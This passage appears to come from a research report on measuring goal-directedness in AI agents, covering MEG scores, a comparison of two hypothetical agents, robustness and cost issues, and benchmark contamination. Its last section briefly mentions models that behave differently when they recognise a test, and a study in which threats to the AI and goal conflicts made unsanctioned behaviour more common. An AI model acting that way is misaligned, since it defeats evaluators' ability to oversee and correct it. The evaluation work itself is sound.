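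Suppose X has a fixed β, while Y acts at random on a fixed share of its moves. Both assumptions fit the scores at the start of this section, and they lead to these results:

| Number of actions | X's accuracy | Y's accuracy | X's MEG | Y's MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 79% | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 75% | 68% | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 56% | 63% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 38% | 60% | 0.42 | 1.02 |

X is better with two or four actions, and Y with eight or sixteen. An average over the four tests would hide this, and would depend on which numbers of actions the evaluator picked. The curves also suggest why each agent makes mistakes. As the number of actions grows, X's accuracy keeps falling, while Y's levels off near 60 per cent, as we would expect if Y usually knows the answer but sometimes acts at random.

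*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar design for episode length. Evaluators would build families of tasks with the same subject, objective, environment and tools, but different numbers of steps. The two systems compared in the paper both failed on 28 prompts, and its records couldn't show whether those tasks were hard, lacked something the systems needed or exposed a shared weakness. Matched tasks would at least separate the effects of length and environment.

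The test should also include changes that preserve difficulty, such as rotating a grid or rewording an instruction. A large change in the score would mean that the system was responding to something irrelevant to the goal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models, reports that agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. It recommends running each task several times, varying the data formats and field order, and reporting how much performance changes.

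Evaluators should check the measure as well as the system. They could start with a case that Tsiokos used, a system with only one available action, which should score zero. They could also add the same number of copies of every action, because any change in MEG would then have to come from the system's behaviour or from an error in the calculation.

Changing one feature at a time can miss combined effects. For example, noise that leaves MEG unchanged in a single decision can lower it sharply in a long maze with one piece of cheese. An evaluator who varied the noise only in a one-step test, and the length only in a test without noise, would not find this. Testing at least the combinations that are likely in real use would help catch such effects.

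### The costs of a standard

The robustness test could require a lot of computation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between X and Y at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator would need about 160 decisions from each agent with two actions and 650 with four. A decision at a junction takes almost no computation, but one decision by a software agent can take minutes. Evaluators with limited computing resources may have to test only the two or three features that matter most for their conclusion.

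Nobody knows the optimal policy for most realistic tasks. A solver of the kind Zhu and colleagues recommend proves that a task is possible, but not that the solver's result is the best possible. If evaluators use the best known result as the ceiling, a system's score can fall when someone finds a better policy. Suppose a random policy gets 20 points, the system gets 60 and the best known policy gets 70. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the best known policy scores 1, the system scores 0.8, but its score drops to 0.5 if someone later finds a policy that gets 100 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw results and the date of the comparison, and call the ceiling "best known" rather than "optimal".

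MEG has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable to calculate in large environments. Calculating it also requires running other policies, which an evaluator can do in a simulated office but not with a company's real customers.

Publishing a test also makes it less useful, because developers may train on its contents, deliberately or not, and models may learn to recognise it. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Most items on the form, such as the number of actions or a random policy's success rate, are facts about the environment that reveal little about the answers. Evaluators who generate environments at random can publish the procedure and keep the environments used for scoring private. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party and including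 that party's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they aren't relying only on the developer's word.

Freezing an environment involves a similar trade-off. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use a computer, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues examined its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser and found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of them, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. A frozen copy would have prevented this, but it would look less like the current web each year, and models might recognise it more easily.

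A standard scale could also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. The Princeton University researchers point out that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can fix or avoid a known set of failures much more easily. Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish the score for each field next to the average, so that readers can weight the fields differently. Evaluators of goal-directedness could likewise publish the success rate, MEG and the reference scores together, without combining them into an index.

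### Comparisons that no correction can rescue

With complete forms for X and Y, a reader could reproduce every row of the table at the start of this section but still couldn't tell which agent would do better with the same number of actions. If either agent is no longer available for testing, no one will be able to find out.

Some environments provide no information about how goal-directed an agent is. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, no adjustment can make its score comparable with one from the corridor.

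The score can also leave out information. If an evaluator publishes only MEG, readers can't tell whether a mouse was seeking the cheese or avoiding it, whereas the success rate would show which. Readers also can't convert a MEG for cheese into a MEG for water unless they have original records that include the water.

Scores for different properties have no exchange rate, even when they share a unit, as empowerment and MEG do if both are in bits.

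Statistics also cannot correct for a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. To make that correction, the evaluator would need to know how each model behaves when it believes a situation is real, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

Studies whose scores aren't comparable may still find an effect in the same direction. Järviniemi and colleagues don't try to match their rates of unsanctioned behaviour to those in earlier work that used different scenarios. They report that threats to the AI and conflicts between its goal and the humans' goals made such behaviour more common in both sets of scenarios. That is a weaker claim than a ranking of models, but it doesn't require a shared scale.
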